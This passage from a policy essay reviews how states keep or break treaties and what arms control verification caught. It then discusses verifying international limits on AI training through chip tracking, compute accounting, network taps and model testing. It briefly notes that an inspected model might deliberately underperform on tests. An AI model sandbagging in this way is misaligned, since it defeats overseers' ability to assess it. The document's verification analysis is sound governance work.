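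An article in War on the Rocks points out that treaties bind states, whoever governs them. If Putin were right that Ukraine's revolution ended Russia's obligations to it, every revolution would cancel a country's agreements. Russia had also separately promised to hold consultations, but it refused to attend the ones Ukraine requested.

Russian officials have since offered more explanations. In 2016 Lavrov claimed that the memorandum contained a single obligation, not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. He repeated this in October 2025 and added that Kyiv had broken a declaration on democracy and minority rights signed at the same time, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian foreign minister cynically claims Russia is not violating Budapest Memorandum* (2025). StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, quotes another Russian official, Belousov, who argued that Western conduct in Kosovo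 and in Ukraine's 2004 election had undermined the memorandum long before 2014. Russia's arguments are inconsistent, since a new state with no agreements could hardly have broken the declaration.

Some of Russia's complaints about the West are fair. Roy Allison, a British scholar of Russian foreign policy, grants that Putin's criticism of Western interventions "certainly has some basis" under Russia's narrow reading of when states may use force, but adds that Russia undermined that position by dismembering Georgia in 2008. The Budapest Memorandum was also a weak instrument. When Belarus complained in 2013 that American sanctions broke its own version of the memorandum, the US embassy in Minsk replied that the document was not legally binding. But Russia also broke a 1997 friendship treaty, ratified by both parliaments, in which it had recognised Ukraine's borders.

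Russia has complied selectively with the European Court of Human Rights. For years it paid most of the compensation the court ordered but seldom changed the practices that had led to the cases. In 2014 the court awarded nearly €1.9 billion to the former shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that the Russian state had dismantled, and in January 2017 Russia's Constitutional Court ruled that the country did not have to pay. After the Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, the Russian parliament barred enforcement of the European court's later judgments.

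In smaller disputes, Russia sometimes complied with rulings while denying that it was doing so. In November 2013 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered it to release the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship that had protested at a Russian oil platform, and the thirty people on board. Russia had boycotted the hearing. It freed the crew within weeks under a general amnesty, released the ship the following summer, and in 2019 paid a €2.7 million settlement to the Netherlands, where the ship was registered. Also in 2019, it returned three Ukrainian naval vessels and their 24 sailors, some months after the tribunal's deadline. But Russia continued its invasion of Ukraine after the International Court of Justice ordered it to stop in March 2022.

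### How the United States leaves

American presidents have more often left agreements than broken them in secret. The ABM Treaty allowed either party to leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, citing the threat of missile attack by terrorists and hostile smaller states, and the treaty ended the following June. Russia responded mildly at first, calling the decision a mistake and declaring itself no longer bound by START II, a nuclear treaty that had never entered into force. Its heavier response came in March 2018, when Putin presented new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences and blamed the American withdrawal for them.

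The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 limited Iran's uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits, but Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, mainly because he thought the deal's terms were poor. The deal had no withdrawal clause, and the State Department had told Congress that it was a set of unsigned political commitments. Iran and the European parties still objected that the Security Council had endorsed it.

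Iran could not do much to the United States in return, and European companies left Iran rather than risk American sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then exceeded them in steps. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, against a limit of 3.67 percent.

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump ordered withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. Both exits took effect a year later. In February 2025 he signed an order that ended American participation in the UN Human Rights Council and told the secretary of state to review every treaty and international organisation the country belonged to. The review was to determine whether each was "contrary to the interests of the United States" (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *Presidential Memoranda Withdraws the US from International Organizations*, 2026).

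The result was a memorandum of 7 January 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). It orders withdrawal from 66 bodies, 31 of them part of the United Nations. Many are obscure, such as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, but the list also includes the UN climate convention, which the Senate approved in 1992, and the UN Register of Conventional Arms, where governments report weapons they have bought and sold. Also on the list are the International Law Commission, which drafted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, and the Venice Commission, which had objected to Russia's constitutional amendments. The review of other treaties is still open.

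This is probably the most systematic use of an instrumental test by any of the three governments, and most of it is lawful. One exception is the withdrawal from the World Health Organization. When Congress approved membership in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country paid its dues for that year. The United States left without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025.

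The United States can leave a treaty more easily than it can join one, for reasons that have little to do with any one president. In *U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty*, a guest post introduced by Krepon (2020), Georgetown law professor David Koplow writes that the Constitution sets a high bar for entering a treaty but is "oddly silent" about how to leave one. The Bush administration used this freedom after losing in court. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had denied dozens of Mexicans on death row the consular help that a treaty guaranteed them. The next year the administration left the protocol that had given the court jurisdiction over such cases.

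### Five governments that usually respect law

Governments that do not describe law as a tool also leave treaties. The 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, had 166 members by late 2025. China, Russia and the United States never joined. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025). The last of the five withdrawals took effect in February 2026. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that they are the largest group of departures from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

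Finland and the Baltic states, which hardly anyone would call lawless, chose to leave the Ottawa Convention banning anti-personnel landmines. In March 2014, as Russia was taking Crimea, the Finnish official Peter Stenlund told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that Finland had "always stressed the importance of adherence to international law", according to a summary by UN Geneva (2014). In 2025, the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs explained in *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025) that Finland needed mines to defend itself in a "deteriorated security environment". About six months after leaving the convention, the Baltic states were among the fourteen governments that signed a statement defending the South China Sea award.

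Poland and the Baltic states announced plans to leave the landmine ban treaty when the threat from Russia had grown and their allies' support had become less certain. The Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (2025) notes that the announcement came soon after the United States suggested it might attach conditions to defending NATO members.

The convention's rules also encouraged them to leave early. A state can withdraw on six months' notice, but not while it is in an armed conflict. In *Legality and Reality* (2026), Delval and Rogers argue that the five governments had seen this rule keep Ukraine from withdrawing and left while they still lawfully could. An AI treaty that barred withdrawal during a crisis might likewise prompt nervous governments to leave before one began.

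Ukraine could not withdraw from the landmine convention, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention until the war ended. It argued that nobody could have foreseen the invasion when Ukraine joined. The Vienna Convention allows a state to suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but Delval and Rogers find the argument hard to sustain because the landmine ban is meant to restrain armies at war. Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful and cites growing evidence that Ukrainian forces have used mines. So Ukraine, which has itself suffered from a neighbour's broken promises, also relied on a doubtful legal argument when its survival was at stake.

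Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the convention. It has been a NATO member since 1949 and helped lead the campaign for the ban. A greater threat made exit more likely but not inevitable, and a government's attachment to a particular treaty still had some influence.

### Attitude, stakes and retaliation

A state's declared attitude to law is a poor predictor of whether it keeps its agreements. China's army adopted legal warfare in 2003, and nearly all of China's compliance with WTO rulings came after that. Russia took Crimea six years before it amended its constitution to put its own law above the decisions of international bodies. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left a treaty without ever saying that they treated law as a tool.

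The stakes explain these decisions better, but the argument is circular if the only evidence that the stakes were high is that a government broke its promise. Where there is evidence from before the decision, it mostly supports the explanation. Beijing had for decades called Taiwan, the South China Sea and Hong Kong questions of sovereignty, but had never said that about tax rebates. Rare earths are an awkward case because Beijing described them as strategic and still complied in 2015. Refusing then would have brought tariffs and lost it goodwill in three of its largest markets.

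Retaliation seems to matter most when the stakes are moderate. The prospect of tariffs could get China to change its export duties, but sanctions did not change its policy in Hong Kong. No foreign government had to punish the five states that left the landmine ban, since mines mainly endanger the people who live near them. These cases are also famous, and governments break famous agreements more often than the thousands of ordinary ones on air traffic, extradition or postal rates. Counting all agreements would make all three powers look better, but it would be little help in predicting whether they would keep a limit on frontier AI, where the stakes would be among the highest.

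A government's attitude toward law affects how it leaves an agreement more than whether it leaves. The five European governments gave notice, explained their reasons and waited the full six months. Bush did roughly the same when he withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2001, whereas Trump ended American participation in the Iran deal on the day he announced the withdrawal.

An open exit is much less dangerous to a treaty partner than a secret breach. In the earlier calculation, a government earned 3 per period by complying and 5 by cheating undetected. A government that leaves openly never gets the 5, because competition without the treaty begins at once. It gains by leaving only if it expects that competition to be worth more than 3, as Bush evidently did with missile defence. Better inspection would not have kept the United States in the ABM Treaty, since it was hiding nothing.

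Notice periods help the side that stays in a treaty, but the side that is leaving can use them too. A government withdrawing from a compute cap could spend six months ordering chips, finishing data centres and preparing training data without breaking the limit. It could then start a training run above the cap on the day the treaty lapsed. If it was already ahead, the other side might not be able to catch up.

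Russia's seizure of Crimea should worry a treaty partner more than any of the withdrawals. Russia never gave notice, and it could not hide the operation, which was shown on television. It denied that the soldiers were Russian and disputed whether the agreement applied. By the time Putin acknowledged the soldiers, in April 2014, Russia had held Crimea for more than a month. A government could similarly insist that a large data centre already photographed by foreign satellites was for weather forecasting, and then argue about whether the treaty covered it.

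## What arms control verification caught and what it missed

Russia's takeover of Crimea was televised, but most treaty breaches happen out of sight, on missile ranges or in laboratories. Arms control has the longest record of rivals trying to catch such breaches. If states that treat law as a tool cheat wherever they expect to get away with it, cheating should be more common under treaties with weak checks.

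Under the first agreements, each side monitored the other with its own satellites, radars and other sensors, which diplomats call *national technical means*. Later agreements added declarations and inspections. Much of the public evidence about breaches comes from the U.S. State Department's annual reports to Congress, which are one party's account. In the 2025 report, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*, which covers 2024, the United States found itself in compliance with all its own obligations.

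### A radar in Siberia

The ABM Treaty banned nationwide missile defences and allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. These radars can detect warheads thousands of kilometres away and, with enough computing power, might also guide interceptors. Because they take years to build, a country planning a nationwide defence would have to start with them. The treaty provided for no inspectors, but each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

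In mid-1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, about 750 kilometres from the nearest Soviet border and facing northeast across Siberia. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. American analysts thought it looked just like the early-warning radar at Pechora and pointed the wrong way for watching space.

The Reagan administration called the Krasnoyarsk radar "almost certainly" a violation of the ABM Treaty in January 1984 and dropped the "almost certainly" a year later. In September 1987 the Soviets let three members of Congress visit the unfinished site, and the next month they stopped construction. In August 1988 the United States said it could not conclude a new strategic arms treaty while the radar stood. In October 1989 Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, admitted to the Soviet parliament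 that the radar openly violated the ABM Treaty. The Soviets then took it down.

The satellites found the radar years before it could operate, but they could not show what it was for. Reagan's officials feared it was part of a nationwide missile defence. Later Soviet accounts suggest that the armed forces wanted to close a gap in their warning coverage to the northeast, and that a lawful site in the far north would have cost much more because it meant building on permafrost. If so, Soviet leaders broke a treaty to save money, and they kept up a false story about the radar for six years.

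The Soviets complained in turn that the United States was replacing its early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, neither of which is on the edge of American territory. Washington answered that radars had stood at both places before the treaty and that it was free to modernise them. The Soviets eventually stopped pressing the point, though the American reading of the treaty was at least debatable.

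### The INF Treaty and the 9M729

Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846 by the June 1991 deadline. The treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, so after the deadline a single missile would have proved a breach.

Each government first gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases. Inspectors checked the lists and watched crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles. They also returned at short notice, up to twenty times a year at first, to look for any that remained. American inspectors were stationed permanently outside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk because it made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. They could X-ray suspicious containers at the gate. Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah in the same way.

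The right to inspect under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, and Russia began flight tests of a new cruise missile, the 9M729, in about 2008. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty let either side test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Russia fired the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could pass as lawful, but together they let Russia develop a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher.

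By the end of 2011, American officials had serious concerns that a Russian missile violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. They raised the matter privately with Russia in May 2013 and accused it publicly in July 2014. For more than three years after that, they did not publicly identify the missile as the 9M729, partly to protect their sources, and Russia said it did not know which missile they meant. Russia had begun deploying it by early 2017. The United States restricted exports to two Russian firms in December 2017, gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty in February 2019, and left that August.

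After the missile was named, Russia said that its maximum range was 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed journalists and foreign officers the missile's container and launcher, but American officials stayed away. The display could not have settled the dispute, because nobody can determine a missile's range by looking at its container. Tracking a flight test or examining the missile's fuel tank might have settled it, but the treaty no longer provided for either.

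Russia also accused the United States of violating the treaty. Its best argument concerned American missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland, which use a type of launcher that fires cruise missiles from warships. The United States said that it had not equipped the land-based launchers to fire them. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, it test-fired a cruise missile from a ground-based launcher of the same family. The test showed that Russia's worry was technically plausible, though it did not prove an earlier breach. Inspections in Romania could have addressed that worry.

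### Counting warheads under New START

According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the treaty gave each missile a unique identifier and required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the Votkinsk factory, which helped American satellites follow it. By the time Russia suspended the treaty, the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

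On up to ten visits a year, the hosts declared how many warheads were on each missile at the base, and inspectors could then count the warheads on one missile. The hosts could cover the warheads as long as the number remained clear.

Suppose that one Russian missile in ten had secretly carried extra warheads. Ten random checks in a year would have had about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one such missile, and thirty checks over three years would have had about a 96 percent chance. A government that cheated on only a handful of missiles could easily escape detection, but it would gain few warheads.

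The two countries lost these checks in stages. They agreed to pause inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19, and in August 2022 Russia refused to restart them. In February 2023 Russia announced it was suspending the treaty and stopped sending data and notifications, though it promised to respect the numerical limits. It tied resumption to an end to American support for Ukraine and to talks that included France and Britain. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, then withheld its own data, notifications and inspection visas. It described these steps as lawful countermeasures that it would reverse if Russia returned to compliance.

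Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. In its 2025 *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, the U.S. State Department therefore could not certify that Russia had stayed within the limit throughout 2024. It assessed that Russia might have exceeded the limit "by a small number" for part of the year. But it had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded it on a large scale, and did not find that the lapse threatened American security. It also acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all its doubts.

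According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the evidence that Russia may have exceeded the warhead caps came from national technical means. So even without Russian help, American analysts could suspect an excess of a few warheads and rule out a large one. CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* reports that a January 2026 assessment again found that Russia had not significantly exceeded the caps.

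Breakout remained possible under New START, which did not cover stored warheads and counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could eventually add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines, and that the United States could add up to 400 on land and, more realistically, 400 to 500 at sea. These changes would take months or years, but crews could load the hundreds of bombs and cruise missiles stored at American bomber bases within days or weeks.

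New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea but never formally replied. On 11 February Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Six days later a senior American official, Christopher Yeaw, said he knew of no agreement to keep observing the limits, RFE/RL reported.

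By late September there was no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). One explanation is that the limits had come to require little restraint, since both countries had planned their forces around them and neither could change those plans quickly. Another is that each still expected the other to respond to an increase. Eight months is too short to distinguish these explanations, and without inspections a modest increase could go unseen.

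In the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, the arms control experts Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein (2026) also point out that an informal promise to keep New START's limits comes without the treaty's definitions. Russia could count its Oreshnik missile, which it has fired at Ukraine, as long-range or intermediate, whichever suits it. In November 2026 Russia, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, the Russian newspaper *Vedomosti* reported. That dialogue may eventually restore some of the contact lost with New START's consultative commission, which last met before the suspension.

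### Iraq, North Korea and nuclear safeguards

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that none has gone missing. These checks are called *safeguards*. Until the 1990s, inspectors in practice looked only at what a country had declared.

Iraq hid much of its nuclear programme from inspectors in the 1980s. They visited its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were building machines to enrich uranium with large magnets, a method that American engineers had used in the 1940s and then abandoned as inefficient. Intelligence agencies missed most of the programme too. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two Iraqi nuclear sites on their target list.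 After the war, UN resolutions gave inspectors the right to go anywhere, and they found more than twenty nuclear sites. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks driving off with the enrichment machines while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

The inspectors had also come close to missing a breakout. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a secret plan to extract weapons-grade uranium from its declared reactor fuel between inspections and make one bomb, but the war stopped it. Iraq admitted to the plan only in 1995, after the official who had overseen its weapons programmes defected to Jordan.

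The IAEA's governing board confirmed in 1992 that inspectors could demand to see undeclared sites, and the agency began analysing dust for traces of nuclear material. In 1997 the IAEA added a model Additional Protocol, under which countries give inspectors more information and access to more places. Adopting one is voluntary, and the U.S. State Department reports that 142 countries had one in force by the end of 2024. Iran signed one but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

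North Korea was the first major test of the new methods. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992, years after its deadline. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant and analysed the dust.

Freshly separated plutonium contains almost no americium, but one type of plutonium decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years, so the ratio of the two shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times between 1989 and 1991. The waste also did not match the plutonium North Korea had declared. American satellite photographs showed what looked like two hidden waste sites, which might have revealed how much plutonium the country had made.

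The IAEA found the discrepancy within a few months. In February 1993 it demanded access to the waste sites, and in March North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and new reactors, and inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The freeze was a gain, but it did not settle how much plutonium North Korea already had. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In September 2024 and January 2025 North Korea publicised visits by its leader, Kim Jong Un, to two enrichment plants.

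China, Russia and the United States have never accepted such inspections of their whole nuclear industries. As recognised nuclear powers, they choose which facilities to open. An AI treaty that required access to undeclared sites would make them accept a kind of inspection they have mostly required of other countries.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, required members to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declared about 72,000 tonnes. Russia and the United States both missed the final deadline of April 2012. Other members accepted new timetables, as managerial scholars would recommend. Russia finished destroying its declared share, about 40,000 tonnes, in September 2017, and the United States finished in July 2023.

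Inspectors could confirm that a country had destroyed what it declared, but not that it had declared everything. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships carried the last of them away in June 2014, during its civil war. Inspectors soon found traces of agents that Syria had not declared. In April 2017 its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, killing more than 80 people.

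The response was stronger than usual. The United States struck a Syrian airbase with 59 cruise missiles within three days of the sarin attack, and struck again in 2018 after another attack. A joint UN and OPCW inquiry blamed Syria for the sarin, and Russia then vetoed the inquiry's renewal. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. None of this gave inspectors a full account of Syria's chemical weapons, but the new government began to cooperate after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. FDD's *Syria Acts To Adhere to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), from a hawkish Washington think tank, credits the new government with taking key steps to eliminate what remained of them.

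In March 2018, five months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent the Soviet Union had developed in secret, and the OPCW confirmed their finding in April. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after handling a discarded bottle of it. The convention bans the use of any poison as a weapon, but its lists of chemicals to declare did not include Novichok agents. Members added them in 2019.

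Britain and its allies expelled about 150 Russian diplomats. The United States certified in 2020 that Russia was in breach, The Washington Times (2020) reported. That August, the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a Novichok agent. He survived, but died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, five European governments said that he had very probably died of epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. Russia maintains that he died of natural causes, according to the Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands* (2026). The finding that the Russian state was responsible rests partly on his having been in its custody, which makes other suspects hard to imagine.

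Under Article IX of the convention, a member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory at short notice, and the other member cannot refuse. Yet no government used this power in the convention's first 25 years. Governments worried that inspectors might find nothing, since a country can clean up a small laboratory in days, or that the target would retaliate with demands of its own.

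After the Navalny finding, the Czech Republic (2026) supported a request for clarification, a milder step under the same article. The European Union (2026) said it was still waiting for a credible answer about the 2020 poisoning. FDD (2026) wanted stronger measures, including inspections of suspect Russian sites and the loss of Russia's voting rights if it refused. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said he had no reason to question the finding but that signing the statement "wasn't our endeavour", according to SAN's *Rubio says US aware of reports Russia poisoned opposition leader*.

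### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Since 1987 its members have promised to exchange information every year about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but the promise is not legally binding, and in 2024 only a little over 110 of the 186 members reported.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme in the early 1970s, around the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory and asked for an explanation in March 1980. The evidence remained disputed for a decade. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain and described an operation that employed tens of thousands of people.

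President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992. American and Russian scientists, led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, then mapped where the victims of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak had been on 2 April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory. Also in 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to let one another visit suspect sites, but the visits ended within a few years and never reached Russia's main military laboratories.

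The U.S. State Department says that Russia absorbed the Soviet biological weapons programme instead of dismantling it, and still runs an offensive programme. As evidence, it cites renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once developed viral weapons, and Russia's yearly declarations of "nothing new". Russia denies the charge. The public evidence is suggestive but far from conclusive, since defensive research also needs modern buildings.

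The State Department is more cautious about China. It assesses that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, which would include several years after China joined the convention in 1984. China has never declared the programme, and the State Department says it does not have enough information to know whether China destroyed what it had. It is also concerned about Chinese military research on toxins but does not call it a violation. Because nobody has the right to inspect, China cannot easily show that it complies, even if it has done so for a long time.

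American claims about other states' weapons have not always been reliable. The first of these compliance reports, in January 1984, was right about the Soviet biological programme. But it also accused the Soviets of helping to spread toxins in Southeast Asia, and scientists later concluded that samples of this "yellow rain" were largely bee droppings. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that inspectors could not find, and its own investigators later found that Iraq had ended them years before. The State Department's distinction between a "violation" and a "concern" makes its recent reports more credible, but foreign governments still have good reason to want evidence they can check themselves.

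The United States also helped keep the convention without inspectors by rejecting a draft inspection protocol in July 2001, after governments had spent six years negotiating it. American officials argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose company secrets and defensive research. AI companies and military laboratories would probably raise the same objections. That September The New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant that could make germs, to study the threat. The US government said the work was defensive, but it would have been deeply suspicious of the same work in Russia.

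### What happened after detection

Verification did best with objects that are large, few and slow to build, such as radars, silos and missiles, and worst with work that fits inside an ordinary, undeclared building. Outsiders mostly learned about such work through accidents, defectors, wars or poisonings.

This pattern fits the expectation that instrumental states cheat where checks are weak. Screening may explain part of it, since states may join treaties they would have kept anyway. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to get rid of expensive missiles that had led the United States to deploy its own in Europe, and he might have scrapped them even with fewer inspections. Some breaches may also have gone undetected.

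Detection rarely led to a quick remedy. The table shows the time from the first solid sign of a breach to the event that came closest to settling the matter.

| Breach | First solid sign | Event that most nearly settled it | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Anthrax deaths, 1979 | Yeltsin's admission, 1992 | 13 |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Satellite photographs, 1983 | Soviet admission, 1989 | 6 |
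| North Korean plutonium | Dust samples, 1992 | Freeze on production, 1994 | 2 |
| 9M729 missile | American concerns, 2011 | End of the INF Treaty, 2019 | 8 |
| Undeclared Syrian agents | Inspectors' samples, 2014 | Fall of Assad, 2024 | 10 |

Diplomats and intelligence officials used some of these years to gather better evidence. For much of the remaining time, governments already believed that a breach had occurred but could not agree on a response or did not want to accept the consequences of one. Dai argues about treaties in general that those best placed to collect information may not be those able to use it to change a state's conduct. Tim Morrison, who worked on arms control in Trump's first White House, told senators in February 2026 that treaties hold only if a cheater expects "a compelling response".

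Krasnoyarsk is the only case in the table where a government fully reversed its breach without a war or a change of regime. Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic arms, and the United States had said it would not conclude one while the radar stood. After 2014, the United States had nothing comparable to withhold from Russia over the 9M729 missile. Russia already faced sanctions over Crimea, and its leaders had complained for years that the INF Treaty barred them from missiles that China could build freely.

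## Whether limits on AI could be checked in time

American satellites found the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk years before it could have worked. A large AI training run can finish in a few weeks and leave the building looking the same, so governments would have less time to notice a breach and less visible evidence of it. Vice President JD Vance has already expressed a related worry. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on monitoring data centres, quotes the remark.

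### What a limit could count

Chips are the easiest thing to count, because frontier models need thousands of specialised processors and a chip, unlike software, is in one place at a time. Inspectors could visit the data centres that a government declares, count the chips, and install cameras to show that none are removed. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

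A server could also check roughly where a new chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must have come from within 300 kilometres of the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what could be in place in about a year. They designed these checks for American export controls but think they could also help monitor a treaty.

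Any count of AI chips would be incomplete from the start. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, or about 100,000 chips if each costs about $30,000.

Very roughly, a current AI chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 10,000 chips about four months and 100,000 chips about twelve days. Including cooling, each chip draws one to two kilowatts. A site with 100,000 chips needs 100 to 200 megawatts, as much as a small city, and satellites can photograph its substations and cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips needs 10 to 20 megawatts, which is normal for a large factory.

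Satellites and spies can give a rough picture of a country's investment in chips and power, but they can't reveal what the chips are computing. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), think the inspected country has to cooperate for anyone to find that out. It could do so through compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' work and inspectors check that the register is true. Suppose a site's 20,000 chips provide 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the register accounts for all but half a million. The missing hours are enough for about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, so a secret run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than four years if the same number of hours went missing every month.

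A treaty could limit what models can do instead of how developers train them. Inspectors would test each model, but they would need to be sure that it was the right one and that it was not deliberately underperforming. A treaty could also limit deployment. Amodo, a company with a commercial interest in verification tools, suggests in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* checking that the model running on particular chips has passed agreed tests. Outsiders would soon notice a forbidden model on sale to the public, but they might never notice one that a company or an army used only internally.

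### Six layers of checks

Mauricio Baker of RAND and four co-authors set out the most detailed scheme for checking limits on AI in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Inspectors would have to confirm that a country's declarations about its computing were both true and complete. In Iraq in the 1980s, nuclear inspectors confirmed that the country's declarations were true, but not that they were complete.

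Baker and his co-authors propose six largely independent layers of checks, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own if fully developed. The table adds an estimate of the secrets each layer could expose.

| Layer | What it could detect | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Work that differs from the declaration | Needs research; insecure chips may need replacing | Few if the chip is secure, almost everything if its supplier left a way in |
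| Taps on cables between chips | Data traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Some versions could fit existing chips; the strongest need new hardware | Pieces of the model, data and code that pass through the tap |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Chip-hours missing from the register | Could fit existing chips, but checking needs a separate trusted site | Little from the meter, more from the code and data needed to re-run work |
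| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that staff know about | Nearly ready | Whatever the employee reveals |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of the work | Nearly ready | Whatever comes up in the interview |
| National intelligence | Any breach, with luck | In use | Whatever the spies can get |

The verification layers that rely on people could offer some assurance soon, but Baker and his co-authors expect that determined states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Their scheme also covers only large-scale work, meaning thousands of chips running for several months.

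*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how the taps might work. Devices on the network record evidence of each computation, and the operator commits to the records before learning which ones inspectors will choose. Inspectors then check a random sample on machines with no outside connection. If 2 percent of a site's records were false and inspectors checked 200 a week, they would have a 98 percent chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of finding at least one in the first week.

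A mismatch would not prove cheating, because chips can give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation if the order in which they add rounded numbers changes. Inspectors would see some mismatches even at honest sites, and would need time to work out which ones mattered.

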